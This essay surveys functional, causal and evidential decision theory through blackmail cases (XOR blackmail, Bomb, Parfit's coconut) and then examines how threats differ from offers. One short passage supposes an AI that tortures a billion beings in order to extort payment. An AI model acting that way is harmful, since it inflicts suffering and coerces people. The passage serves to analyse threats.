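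Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that for an FDT agent, refusing dominates paying, meaning that she does better by refusing whether or not there are termites. They calculate that someone who pays and has termites loses $1,001,000. This can't happen if the predictor is infallible, because an agent whose policy is to pay never gets a letter when she has termites. The two policies then do equally well if there are termites, and refusing saves $1,000 if there aren't. This weak dominance is enough for the argument.

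Soares told his correspondent that the case doesn't need a perfect predictor, and that even one who is right 51% of the time might be enough. If an evidential agent starts out thinking that termites are as likely as not, a letter from such a predictor leads her to put the chance of termites at 49% if she pays and 51% if she refuses. That difference is worth $20,000 to her, so she still pays the $1,000. Causal and FDT agents refuse however accurate the predictor is. In mechanical blackmail, an FDT agent pays if the predictor makes too many mistakes, because refusing then risks losing $1,000,000 that she could have saved for $1,000, a risk she doesn't face with the termite letter.

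"Blackmail" is a poor name for this problem, because the predictor doesn't put the termites in the house or offer to remove them, and he does nothing to the agent if she refuses. The letter is always good news for an agent who would pay and bad news for one who would refuse, so an evidential agent pays in order to have received good news. David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news" and thought it irrational.

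Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but offer a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Before that, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure any later flash is red too. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will choose the same way each time he sees red.

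John sees a red flash. If he doesn't pay the dollar, he thinks there is a 90% chance that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the flash is weaker evidence that he will be tortured, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself. His estimate falls to between 50% and 90%, so as an evidential agent he pays. Paying makes the light less informative but doesn't affect the coin, so causal and FDT agents don't pay.

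This argument depends on how John should treat evidence when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that he should learn from seeing red only that at least one flash is red, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on this view he has no reason to pay. This dispute doesn't arise in XOR blackmail if the predictor works out what the agent will do without simulating her. If he simulates her receiving the letter, she can't be sure that she is the real person. The same view would then imply that the letter is no evidence about termites, so even an evidential agent would refuse.

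## Is it irrational to refuse once the threat has been made?

A fallible blackmailer will occasionally send a letter to an FDT agent who refuses to pay. The agent can then save $1,000,000 by paying $1,000, and refusing won't prevent a letter that has already arrived. Many philosophers think she should pay. They can say that refusing is now a mistake even if they agree that refusers lose less on average and that she was wise to become one.

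### A dollar, a dog and a father

Schwarz argued in 2018 that it is. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his objections on his blog after the journal rejected it. In his example, a woman can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. She knows she will never be in this position again, so refusing won't deter anyone. If the blackmailer is accurate enough, an FDT agent refuses, because such blackmailers rarely write to people who refuse. Schwarz asks how that can matter to someone who already has the letter, since her only remaining choice is between paying and ruin.

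Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about this case from premises the other accepts. He also doubts that the success of FDT agents can settle the matter, because one has to count the letters they never receive to conclude that they do better than people who pay. He prefers to ask how well a theory's followers do in each problem they face, however they came to face it.

A commenter on his review described a case with ordinary sums and no crime. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that on Monday she had just read the paper on FDT and worked out that the theory would tell him to return the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. Fred already has the $20, and Alice can't take it from him. If he follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and hands over the $9.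 This is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and smaller prizes. The commenter suspected that one-boxing appeals to people partly because someone who already has a million looks greedy for wanting another thousand, which doesn't apply to Fred, who would only be keeping his wages.

Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If staying childless were the right choice under FDT, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have a child. A follower of CDT would stay childless and be happier.

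Commenters objected that the father can't have faced quite the same choice unless his own birth depended on the grandfather's following FDT, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe his father faced the same choice. But the happy follower of CDT in the comparison was born because his father did not reason as he does. If CDT ran in families, most of its followers in this position would never have been born, and the comparison leaves them out. The example does show how far FDT goes beyond asking which disposition would serve an agent best, since nothing the man does to his own character now could affect whether his father had him.

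An agent doesn't need FDT to resist blackmail. Schwarz would build a CDT agent with a sense of pride, who would rather see both herself and the blackmailer ruined than give in. Refusing is then what she most wants to do, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. This may be a good account of why people refuse, but it doesn't help an agent who cares only about money. A commenter also complained that it blurs the difference between what an agent wants and how she pursues it.

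### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with no blackmailer and much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted she would take Right, and otherwise left that box empty. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, he explains that he predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left, where she can see it. If she takes Left, she will burn to death. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

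CDT and EDT both recommend Right, but an FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her decision function output "Left" in this situation, the simulation would have output "Left" too, the predictor would have left the box empty, and she would have saved $100. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, a policy of taking Left costs her *D* / 10²⁴ on average, and taking Right costs her about $100. Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than 10²⁶, or $100 trillion trillion. The calculation is the same as for mechanical blackmail, but with a far more accurate predictor.

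MacAskill thinks refusing at that point violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes every decision theory should respect. If an agent is certain what each option would bring, she should take the one that brings her the most. Someone might reply that nobody should be completely certain about the world, but he points out that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same objection.

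Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay the driver once she is safely in town. So anyone who thinks paying is rational, and not just decent, has already rejected the principle. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case that makes rejecting it harder to accept. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only the people he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit, and he is right 99.9% of the time. An FDT agent who wakes up will cut off her leg when the thirty years are over. She is in the hitchhiker's position, except that she gives up a leg instead of $1,000, does so after thirty years instead of a drive into town, and has made no promise to anyone.

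MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, she took it, and the real agent, who sees a bomb, can conclude that the predictor made a mistake. The real agent's choice on seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so even an updateless agent takes Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

In that version, the agent can't rule out that she is the simulation. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a purely selfish person would still take Right. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing whatever she picks, and if she is real, Left will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. People plausibly care about themselves in this way. The commenter concluded that Bomb is a good objection to UDT as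 a theory for humans, though perhaps not as a theory for AI systems, which needn't have such values.

### Supposing that a function gave a different answer

Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would follow if FDT gave a different output, and Schwarz doubts that one is possible. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. That method doesn't help here, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. It would imply that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

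The agent must also stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic refutes, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by Joyce that derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler requirements on preferences. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that an agent's beliefs remain coherent when she supposes that she performs an act.

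He also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT recommending a different act in the blackmail problem can hold fixed what it recommends in an unrelated problem. If she can't, she may choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would bring about in another.

One could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what the agent would expect if she *learned* that her function outputs a given act. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Such an agent would abstain in the smoking version of the gum problem, and FDT's defenders consider abstaining a decisive mistake when EDT recommends it. Schwarz suggests that she suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses the act. This has the same problem unless she can imagine being that kind of agent without the genes that usually go with it.

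Abram Demski, a decision theorist who defends UDT, grants much of this in his replies to MacAskill. He calls the difficulty grave, and says it would seem damning to him if some other theory could avoid it. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, has so far produced only something closer to EDT's hypotheticals. Demski argued that CDT must face the problem too, because physics is a kind of mathematics and so a physical event that doesn't happen is a mathematical impossibility, but he has since withdrawn that argument. Schwarz sees no such problem for CDT, because a causal theorist who considers taking one box imagines a possible world in which her decision function outputs one-boxing and she acts on it.

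Demski points out that the problem doesn't arise in every case. In Bomb, one can list the two policies, work out from the description how often each leads to a fire or a $100 fee, and compare the averages. The objection that FDT is undefined is therefore weakest in Bomb, which is also the case where FDT's advice looks worst.

### When do two processes run the same function?

An FDT agent one-boxes because the predictor runs her decision function or something close to it. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't work like this. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might go by nationality. The predictor needs only to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. An FDT agent would treat the link as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although one-boxers would still leave richer. *When to take one box, when to take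 two* (2026) develops this objection with a concrete case in which the predictor sorts people into categories. It concludes that if the riches of one-boxers count against CDT in that case, they count equally against FDT.

Demski accepts that an FDT agent might take both boxes against such a crude predictor. That is consistent, but it makes FDT somewhat less appealing, since people who favour one-boxing rarely ask how the predictor makes its predictions.

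MacAskill then imagines a physical process, such as a lesion, that influences both what people choose and what is in the box. An FDT agent two-boxes in this case. He then changes the process in tiny steps until it amounts to a person making forecasts. At some step the agent must switch to one-boxing, although almost nothing has changed. Demski answers that every theory has such switching points. An agent who maximises expected utility, for example, will change her choice when a small change makes one option's value exceed another's.

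This answer works if the agent can be unsure whether the process depends on her function. Suppose she thinks the forecast would be perfect if it did. She then switches once her probability that it does passes 0.1%. At that point the two options are equally good, so the jump is harmless. But she can be unsure only if there is a fact about whether the process depends on her function, and MacAskill denies that there is one.

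His example is a pair of calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country, which shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The two compute different functions if the foreign symbol means what ours does, but the same function if people there put a minus sign on positive numbers and leave negative ones unmarked. The machines' physical workings don't determine which description is correct. On most accounts of computation, any physical process also computes a great many functions at once. If part of the American economy happened to compute the agent's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

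*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a way around this. Its agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making once she has relabelled their inputs and outputs, using the methods engineers use to check that two programs do the same job. She departs from CDT only if she finds a match she can benefit from, and she weights the gain by the probability that the match is real. The two calculators match, and the approach needs no other facts about them. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the economy, so she ignores the economy. Her choices still switch as a predictor becomes more sophisticated, but only where she gains or loses a usable match.

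This answers the charge of vagueness better than it answers the charge of error. The agent still assumes that settling her own output also settles the output of the matching process. A causal theorist who understands exactly which processes match will still deny that assumption.

In a further objection, Bentham's Bulldog imagines a gene and a simulation that each predict people's choices with 99.9% accuracy and are wrong about exactly the same people, so they always give the same forecast. An FDT agent nevertheless two-boxes if the predictor checks the gene and one-boxes if he runs the simulation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* calls it obvious that the method shouldn't matter. If both signals went to the person filling the box and he used whichever arrived first, nobody would care which one that was.

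The objection would also count against CDT. Suppose a camera replaces the simulation. It watches the agent choose, and someone then fills the box or leaves it empty according to what the camera shows. The camera makes mistakes about the same 0.1% of people, so it always agrees with the gene. A CDT agent one-boxes if the camera controls the money, because her choice then causes the box to be full, and two-boxes if the gene does. She has to care which signal is used even though the two never differ. An FDT agent treats the simulation as a CDT agent treats the camera, and the dispute is again over whether she is right to do so.

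### Parfit, Gauthier and the coconut

Philosophers argued over the same issue before FDT existed. In the 1980s David Gauthier defended constrained maximisation. As Stephen Darwall explains it, this theory tells a person to keep mutually beneficial agreements in a prisoner's dilemma and otherwise do whatever serves her best. People who accept the theory do better because others will make agreements with them. Gauthier concluded that it is the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely a useful one to believe. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this theory, which is closely related to their own.

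Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, identifies Gauthier's assumption that if someone acquires a disposition because she reasonably believes it will make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it. Parfit tests this assumption with threats. A disposition to ignore threats can benefit someone if others can see that she has it. Suppose that someone has acquired this disposition, and a man with a bomb threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. By Gauthier's assumption, it is rational for her to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks it plainly isn't, even though she had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. The case differs from Schwarz's $1 blackmail mainly in how much harm refusing causes.

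Gauthier at first accepted the conclusion. He took the same view of nuclear deterrence, then the pressing real case, in which a country may have good reason to threaten retaliation yet gain nothing by retaliating once the missiles have landed. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), the philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Lewis held that whether to threaten and whether to carry out the threat are logically independent questions, whereas Gauthier held that if the threat was rational, carrying it out needed no separate justification.

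According to Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, still counts it as rational to keep an assurance but no longer to carry out a threat that has failed. On this later view, an agent should not act on an intention if doing so leaves her worse off than if she had never formed it. In the cases that FDT's defenders care about, this test supports some of their verdicts and contradicts others.

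| Situation | What an FDT agent does | Is she better off than if she had never been disposed to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safely in town | Pays $1,000 | Yes, she is alive |
| Transparent boxes, box B full | Leaves $1,000 behind | Yes, she has the million |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin landed heads | Pays $1,000 | No |
| Blackmail letter has come by mistake | Refuses and loses $1,000,000 | No, she would have lost $1,000 |
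| Bomb, note has come by mistake | Takes Left and dies | No, she would have lost $100 |

The test matches many people's intuitions, but an accurate blackmailer will foresee that an agent who follows it will give in once the letter arrives. The agent therefore loses the benefits of being hard to threaten, though she keeps those of being trustworthy.

Gauthier's original view also has to specify when a disposition must be beneficial. A disposition to retaliate may be the best one for a country to have before an attack, but the country would be better off without it afterwards. Updateless theories do specify the time, since an agent who follows them judges every policy by the beliefs she held at the start. Parfit would ask why she should keep deferring to those beliefs once she knows more.

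### Which replies beg the question?

Demski compares complaints about Bomb to those of a gambler who has just lost. A gambler who takes a good bet and loses hasn't made a mistake. Someone who takes Left in Bomb has a policy that, by the terms of the problem, works in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. He adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with that whole process.

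The comparison with a losing gambler is persuasive only if the agent has already made her choice. The gambler can't take back his stake, but the agent in Bomb hasn't yet picked a box. A causal theorist can accept that the policy was a good bet and still say that the agent should now take Right. Replying that she is still choosing the policy assumes what is in dispute. Guaranteed Payoffs is no more neutral, because it requires the agent to judge her options given what she now knows, which updateless theorists reject.

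MacAskill has a weaker argument against judging choices by earlier beliefs. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. An updateless agent would also choose hummus, because even by her earlier beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like.

Other defenders stress that the awful situation almost never arises. If the predictor were perfect, an agent who would take Left could never see the bomb, and Soares's point about making bad outcomes inconsistent would apply. Schwarz and MacAskill both make their predictors fallible to block this reply. The reply then becomes a claim about averages, which they already accept. But a real person who found such a note would have far better reason to think someone had misled her about the predictor than to think it had made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion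 mistake, so we have little reason to trust our instincts about what it would be like to be certain of the story. Schwarz's $1 blackmailer needn't be nearly so accurate, so his case has less of this problem.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) answers MacAskill on Bomb directly. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook the problems' stipulation that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. It concludes that, given this dependence, the answer to Newcomb's problem must be one-boxing. Some critics may well have overlooked the dependence. But a causal theorist can accept it and still hold that only the effects of the act should guide the agent, so the "must" begs the question.

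*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT by arguing that for every predictor who deceives or punishes FDT agents, one can invent another who does the same to CDT agents. It concludes that these cases cancel out, leaving only fair problems, where FDT does best. This answers some of the examples in Bentham's Bulldog's essay, but not Bomb, where the predictor deceives nobody and responds only to what the agent would do. Critics object to the act FDT recommends there, and equally many cases where CDT agents lose money wouldn't make that act more sensible.

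The best reply to the critics uses their own standard. Demski observes that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Causal theorists can't call this argument circular, because it relies on what CDT recommends. But the argument supports a conclusion about which procedure to adopt, and Parfit's coconut example is meant to show that this doesn't settle how one should act. Moving from the procedure to the act requires Gauthier's assumption or something like it.

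The reply doesn't apply to Bomb. A CDT agent can gain a better prediction by changing her disposition only if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and the predictor in Bomb is long dead. Before she looks in the box, the only benefit she would see in binding herself to take Left is saving $100 if the box is empty. The reply works far better in cases where blackmailers have not yet chosen their victims.

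### Commitments and policies

MacAskill suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are rational, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which decision procedure is best for an agent to have. MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to each thing we might evaluate, including dispositions and acts. An agent can be right to become a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, because others will treat her better, and still be right to defect in a particular one. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since the disposition and the act are different things.

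In July 2026 a contributor to LessWrong developed a similar idea called "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that an agent who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should often do so. She can't foresee every such situation, so she should bind herself now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. She will then act like an FDT agent, refusing the blackmailer, paying the driver and taking Left in Bomb. But she needn't believe that taking Left is rational, or that she can affect the past. She acts out of loyalty to a plan she had good reason to make, and can admit that she would do better to break it. She uses decision theory to judge which choices are rational, and commitment theory to decide when to force her future self to be irrational.

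The proposal removes much of the dispute over the word "rational", but it gives up part of what FDT promised. In mechanical blackmail, an FDT agent was supposed to refuse even if she had not bound herself beforehand. A person who first hears of the general commitment after the letter arrives has no earlier plan to follow. A causal agent also has no reason to extend the commitment to predictors who have already examined her, and retro blackmail exploits this gap. People may also be unable to bind themselves so thoroughly. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* remarked that someone who "pre-commits" to washing the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. The contributor who proposed commitment theory thinks the psychological change is possible, but doubts that the proposal can ultimately avoid the metaphysical questions.

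In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford master's thesis, Barnett also holds that refusing can be rational, but tries to derive this from causation alone. Barnett thinks CDT is right that only causal dependence matters, but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations, which respond to how an agent would act. In policy-based causal decision theory, the agent evaluates policies, and a predictor's response to a policy counts as one of that policy's effects. She can therefore one-box without imagining that mathematics is different. She must also ignore some of what she has observed. Barnett admits that this is counter-intuitive, but argues that others can rely on an agent's assurances only if she does it.

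Much then depends on what a policy is and when it exists, which Barnett discusses in part of the thesis. If the agent's policy is a state she was in before the prediction, it can cause the prediction, but a causal theorist will say that she can no longer choose it. If she adopts the policy when she reads the letter, it cannot have influenced the blackmailer. FDT avoids this dilemma by treating her choice as the output of a function that doesn't exist at any particular time, but it therefore needs the impossible suppositions that Barnett's theory was meant to avoid.

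## What makes a proposal a threat and not an offer?

An agent who turned down every proposal she disliked would escape blackmail but miss good bargains. To refuse threats and still trade, she has to tell threats from offers. Suppose a man tells a woman to pay him $1,000 or he will burn her car. He could also phrase this as an offer to spare the car if she pays him $1,000. She values the car at $10,000, so with either wording she loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing.

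She would face the same two losses if her car were stuck in the path of a flood and a tow-truck driver offered to move it for $1,000. Most people would say that the arsonist is threatening her and the driver is making her an offer. They judge each proposal against a different *baseline*, the outcome they compare it with. Both options the arsonist gives her are worse than keeping her car and her money, while paying the driver leaves her $9,000 better off than losing the car to the flood. Her payoffs are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to determine the baseline.

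In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) doubts that threats and promises are separate things. He calls them different aspects of one tactic, committing in advance to respond in a certain way to another person's choice. Most threats need a promise to work. To get spies to come forward, a government must promise immunity to those who do, as well as threaten to hunt down the rest. Likewise, the woman has no reason to pay unless she believes that the arsonist will then leave her car alone.

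A proposal can be a threat even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the person threatened. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to blow his brains out on your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. If you know he has arranged things so that he will have to do it if you refuse, you will hand over the toast, just as you might if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

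### Baselines and warnings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces the modern debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem in the same year. For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if it would leave its recipient worse off than "the normal or natural or expected course of events" would, and an offer otherwise.

"Expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and moral baselines. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so the slave owner is making a threat.

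The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that the recipient's preferences should always decide whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. On that view, an employer who said he would fire shirkers would be coercing his workers, because they would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. On Alan Wertheimer's more influential account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights.

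A moral baseline is useful for deciding whether someone is to blame for what she did under pressure, but less useful for deciding whether to give in. The slave owner is plainly making a threat in the moral sense. Yet he already beats the slave every day, so he would presumably continue even if he knew the slave would refuse.

Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings is closer to what the agent needs. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his essay, describes an employer who says he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing only to deter them, he is making a threat. If he would close anyway and only wants to inform them, he is giving a warning. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote. His knowing that the workers could not be deterred would help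 them only in the first case, because he would then have no reason to commit himself to closing.

### Three tests and two kinds of fire

One way to find the baseline is to ask whether the woman is worse off than she would be if the proposer did not exist. We can call this the absence test. Without the arsonist her car would be safe, and without the driver it would be flooded, so only the arsonist is threatening her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a similar "subtraction baseline", according to a second *Coercion* handout (2026). He pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but isn't threatening them.

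The absence test is too crude if taken literally. If the arsonist had once saved the woman's life, she would be worse off had he never existed, but he would still be threatening her car. We have to imagine away only his part in her present danger. The philosopher David Zimmerman does this in a case where an employer prevents a destitute woman from leaving an island by boat, then offers her a pittance to work for him. Zimmerman compares the offer with what she could have had if the employer hadn't interfered, and concludes that it is coercive.

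The motive test is whether the proposer would do the harm for any reason other than to extract payment. Yudkowsky uses it in the comments on Armstrong's *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013), where he says that a blackmailer who would lose something by publishing a victim's letters wouldn't bother if the victim ignored such threats. Suppose starting the fire would cost the arsonist $200 in petrol and risk. He would then burn the car only to get money. But if he enjoys fires so much that he would pay $500 to watch one, he would burn it even if he knew she would never pay.

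The motive test can also count a refusal to help as a threat. A commenter on Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) imagines someone who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you give him $1,000. Another suggests asking what he would do if he didn't think you could respond to incentives. If he would save the child anyway, he is blackmailing you; otherwise, he is selling you a rescue. A tow-truck driver's demand for payment would also count as a threat if he would be so unhappy to see the car ruined that he would move it for nothing if he had to.

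A third possible test, the prediction test, is whether he made the proposal only because he expected her to comply. The table shows the results of all three tests, assuming each man can predict her perfectly.

| Who asks for $1,000 | Is she worse off than without him? | Would he burn or abandon the car only to extract payment? | Did he ask because he expected her to pay? | What she loses if he knows she would refuse |
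|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsonist who loses $200 by starting a fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Arsonist who enjoys fires | Yes | No | Yes | $10,000 |
| Ordinary tow-truck driver | No | No | Yes | $10,000 |
| Tow-truck driver who would help for free | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The prediction test alone can't separate threats from offers. A threatener won't bother with someone he knows won't give in, but a driver offering a paid ride also won't bother with someone he knows won't pay. As a commenter on Nesov's post observed, the difference is that an agent wants a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick her.

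The motive test matches the last column in every row, so it is the best guide to when a predictable refusal helps. It doesn't quite match ordinary speech. Another commenter insisted that a man who enjoys blowing up cars is still blackmailing you if he demands money to stop. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a woman who refused him on principle would lose her car, because he would still enjoy blowing it up.

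Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion using both a baseline and the proposer's motives. The extorter must do best if the victim surrenders, and must do worse by carrying out the threat than by backing down or never making it. The victim must be worse off than in the default outcome whether she surrenders or suffers the harm. The first arsonist meets these conditions. The driver who would help for free also meets them, but only if free help is the default.

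People often disagree about the default. Armstrong points out that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

### When did the threat begin?

Suppose an AI creates a billion beings, tortures them, and then offers to stop permanently in return for a payment. Whether an updateless agent should pay depends on why the AI started. If the AI tortures them because it enjoys doing so, it would have done so even if it knew the agent would refuse to pay, and a small payment buys an enormous benefit. If the AI started in order to extract the payment, the agent should refuse, because an AI that foresaw the refusal would have had no reason to start.

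But the AI might have given itself a taste for torture long ago so that people would pay it to stop. It would now continue whether or not anyone paid, so it looks like a trader if we consider only its present motives. We have to apply the prediction test to the whole history of the danger and ask whether the AI would have acquired this taste if it had expected nobody to pay. The agent may be unable to find out. The AI may also have started because it wrongly predicted that she would pay. She then faces the same choice as someone who receives a blackmail letter in error.

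The danger can depend on payment even if nobody planned it that way. Armstrong describes a photographer who happens to catch an adulterous couple in a picture and charges them a fee to suppress it. But perhaps photographers can make a living only where they often catch such couples. They would then be in business because couples pay, even if none of them intends to extort anyone, and a general policy of refusing would leave fewer of them in business. The dependence on payment is therefore what matters, and bad intent is only the usual sign of it.

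### Is "blackmail" just a name for what we should refuse?

Vladimir Nesov argued that the advice "don't respond to blackmail" is less informative than it sounds. We seem to recognise blackmail by comparing our options with a default in which the blackmailer leaves us alone, but that default is no longer available once he has made his demand. Nesov asked why it should matter more than any other unavailable outcome, such as one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives us $1,000.

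He suggests that "blackmail" is what the judgment that we shouldn't cooperate "feels like from the inside". On this view, we first judge that we shouldn't comply, by a process we don't understand, and then call the situation blackmail. If so, a rule against complying with blackmail covers only proposals we have already decided to reject.

One commenter replied that a convincing commitment to refuse could have prevented the blackmail, but no commitment could have brought the Flying Spaghetti Monster into existence. This explains why the default is relevant even though it can no longer happen. Nesov accepted that people draw the distinction easily, but he wanted a formal account of which unreal situations an agent should consider. FDT's critics complain that it lacks the same account.

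Later in the thread, Nesov offered a "current guess" that blackmail resembles counterfactual mugging. In both, the agent accepts a loss in the world she observes for the sake of worlds she doesn't. She refuses blackmail to make it less probable that she faces the demand in the first place. A commenter objected that this also describes a nuclear blackmailer, who commits himself to a disastrous war to make his victim's defiance less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer, unlike his victim, can still decide not to make threats at all.

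Nesov is right that payoffs alone don't identify blackmail, but it doesn't follow that we use the word only to express our verdict. Whether the arsonist would burn the car of someone who could never pay is a fact about him, even if the woman has no opinion about what to do.

In Armstrong's 2013 thread, Oscar Cunningham tries to do without a special category for threats by treating blackmail as a problem of dividing the gains from an agreement. If the first arsonist burns the car, she loses $10,000 and he loses $200, so agreeing to spare it saves them $10,200 in total. The natural division is for each to keep what they saved, which is what happens if he leaves her alone. If he demands $1,000, he is asking for $1,200 of the total, and she can refuse for the same reason she would refuse any greedy bargainer.

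The commenter wedrifid put this in terms of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. On this view, we call a proposal extortion when we have decided to reject the split. Nesov found this explanation satisfactory. But both versions need a standard of fairness, which is hard to find when there is no obvious way to divide the gains. Cunningham's natural division is also the same as the old baseline.

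In an example from Armstrong's *Semi-open thread*, a contract leaves the baseline unclear. A man agrees to make a car for £100, but the contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150. The buyer much prefers black and assumes that nobody would use green. The maker then demands more money for a black car. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, thought this an easy case because both parties had reasonably presumed the car would be black. The motive test gives the same answer without interpreting the contract. Green paint would cost the maker an extra £149, so he would use it only to extract payment.

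### Threats against a group

A person may make a threat partly to influence people other than its target. Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* (2014) gives the example of plea bargaining in the United States, where prosecutors threaten defendants with long lists of charges to make them plead guilty to a lesser charge and avoid a trial. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally need to try a defendant who refuses and secure a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never accept a plea bargain may therefore make prosecutors more likely to choose her for such a trial. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

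Suppose the arsonist demands $1,000 from each of twenty car owners and knows that one of them will refuse. Burning her car costs him $200, but he hopes to collect $19,000 from the other nineteen. Burning it is worthwhile for him if it makes each of them just over one percentage point more likely to pay. This is still a threat under the motive test, because he burns the car only to extract payment, but he wants that payment from the other owners. Her refusal therefore doesn't remove his reason to threaten her, and she loses $10,000 instead of $1,000.

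Someone who makes threats might hope that somebody refuses, so that he can show he carries them out. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that a person who keeps his promises builds a reputation for keeping them, but a threat that works is never carried out, so it gives no evidence that the next one would be. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* contrasts extortion with threatening to walk away from a deal. Others stop negotiating with someone who often wrecks deals, but an extorter's victims can't avoid him so easily.

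If all twenty owners were updateless agents who knew they reasoned alike, they would all refuse and he would have no reason to begin. A smaller group may not be enough to deter him. If he burns the car of everyone who refuses and collects from everyone else, he still makes $800 when sixteen refuse, and loses money only when at least seventeen do.

Refusers might do better if the extortionist could identify them, since burning their cars wouldn't necessarily show him or anyone else how the other owners will behave. But as a commenter on Armstrong's plea-bargaining post noted, the other owners would have to know that he can identify refusers. Otherwise they might see a refuser go unpunished and decide to refuse too. Another commenter compared prosecutors to a simple computer script that offers everyone a bargain and punishes everyone who turns it down, whatever they say about their decision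 theory. A third replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, and would have to abandon it if enough defendants refused. He had seen estimates that 90% or more of cases end in plea bargains, far more than the courts could bring to trial.

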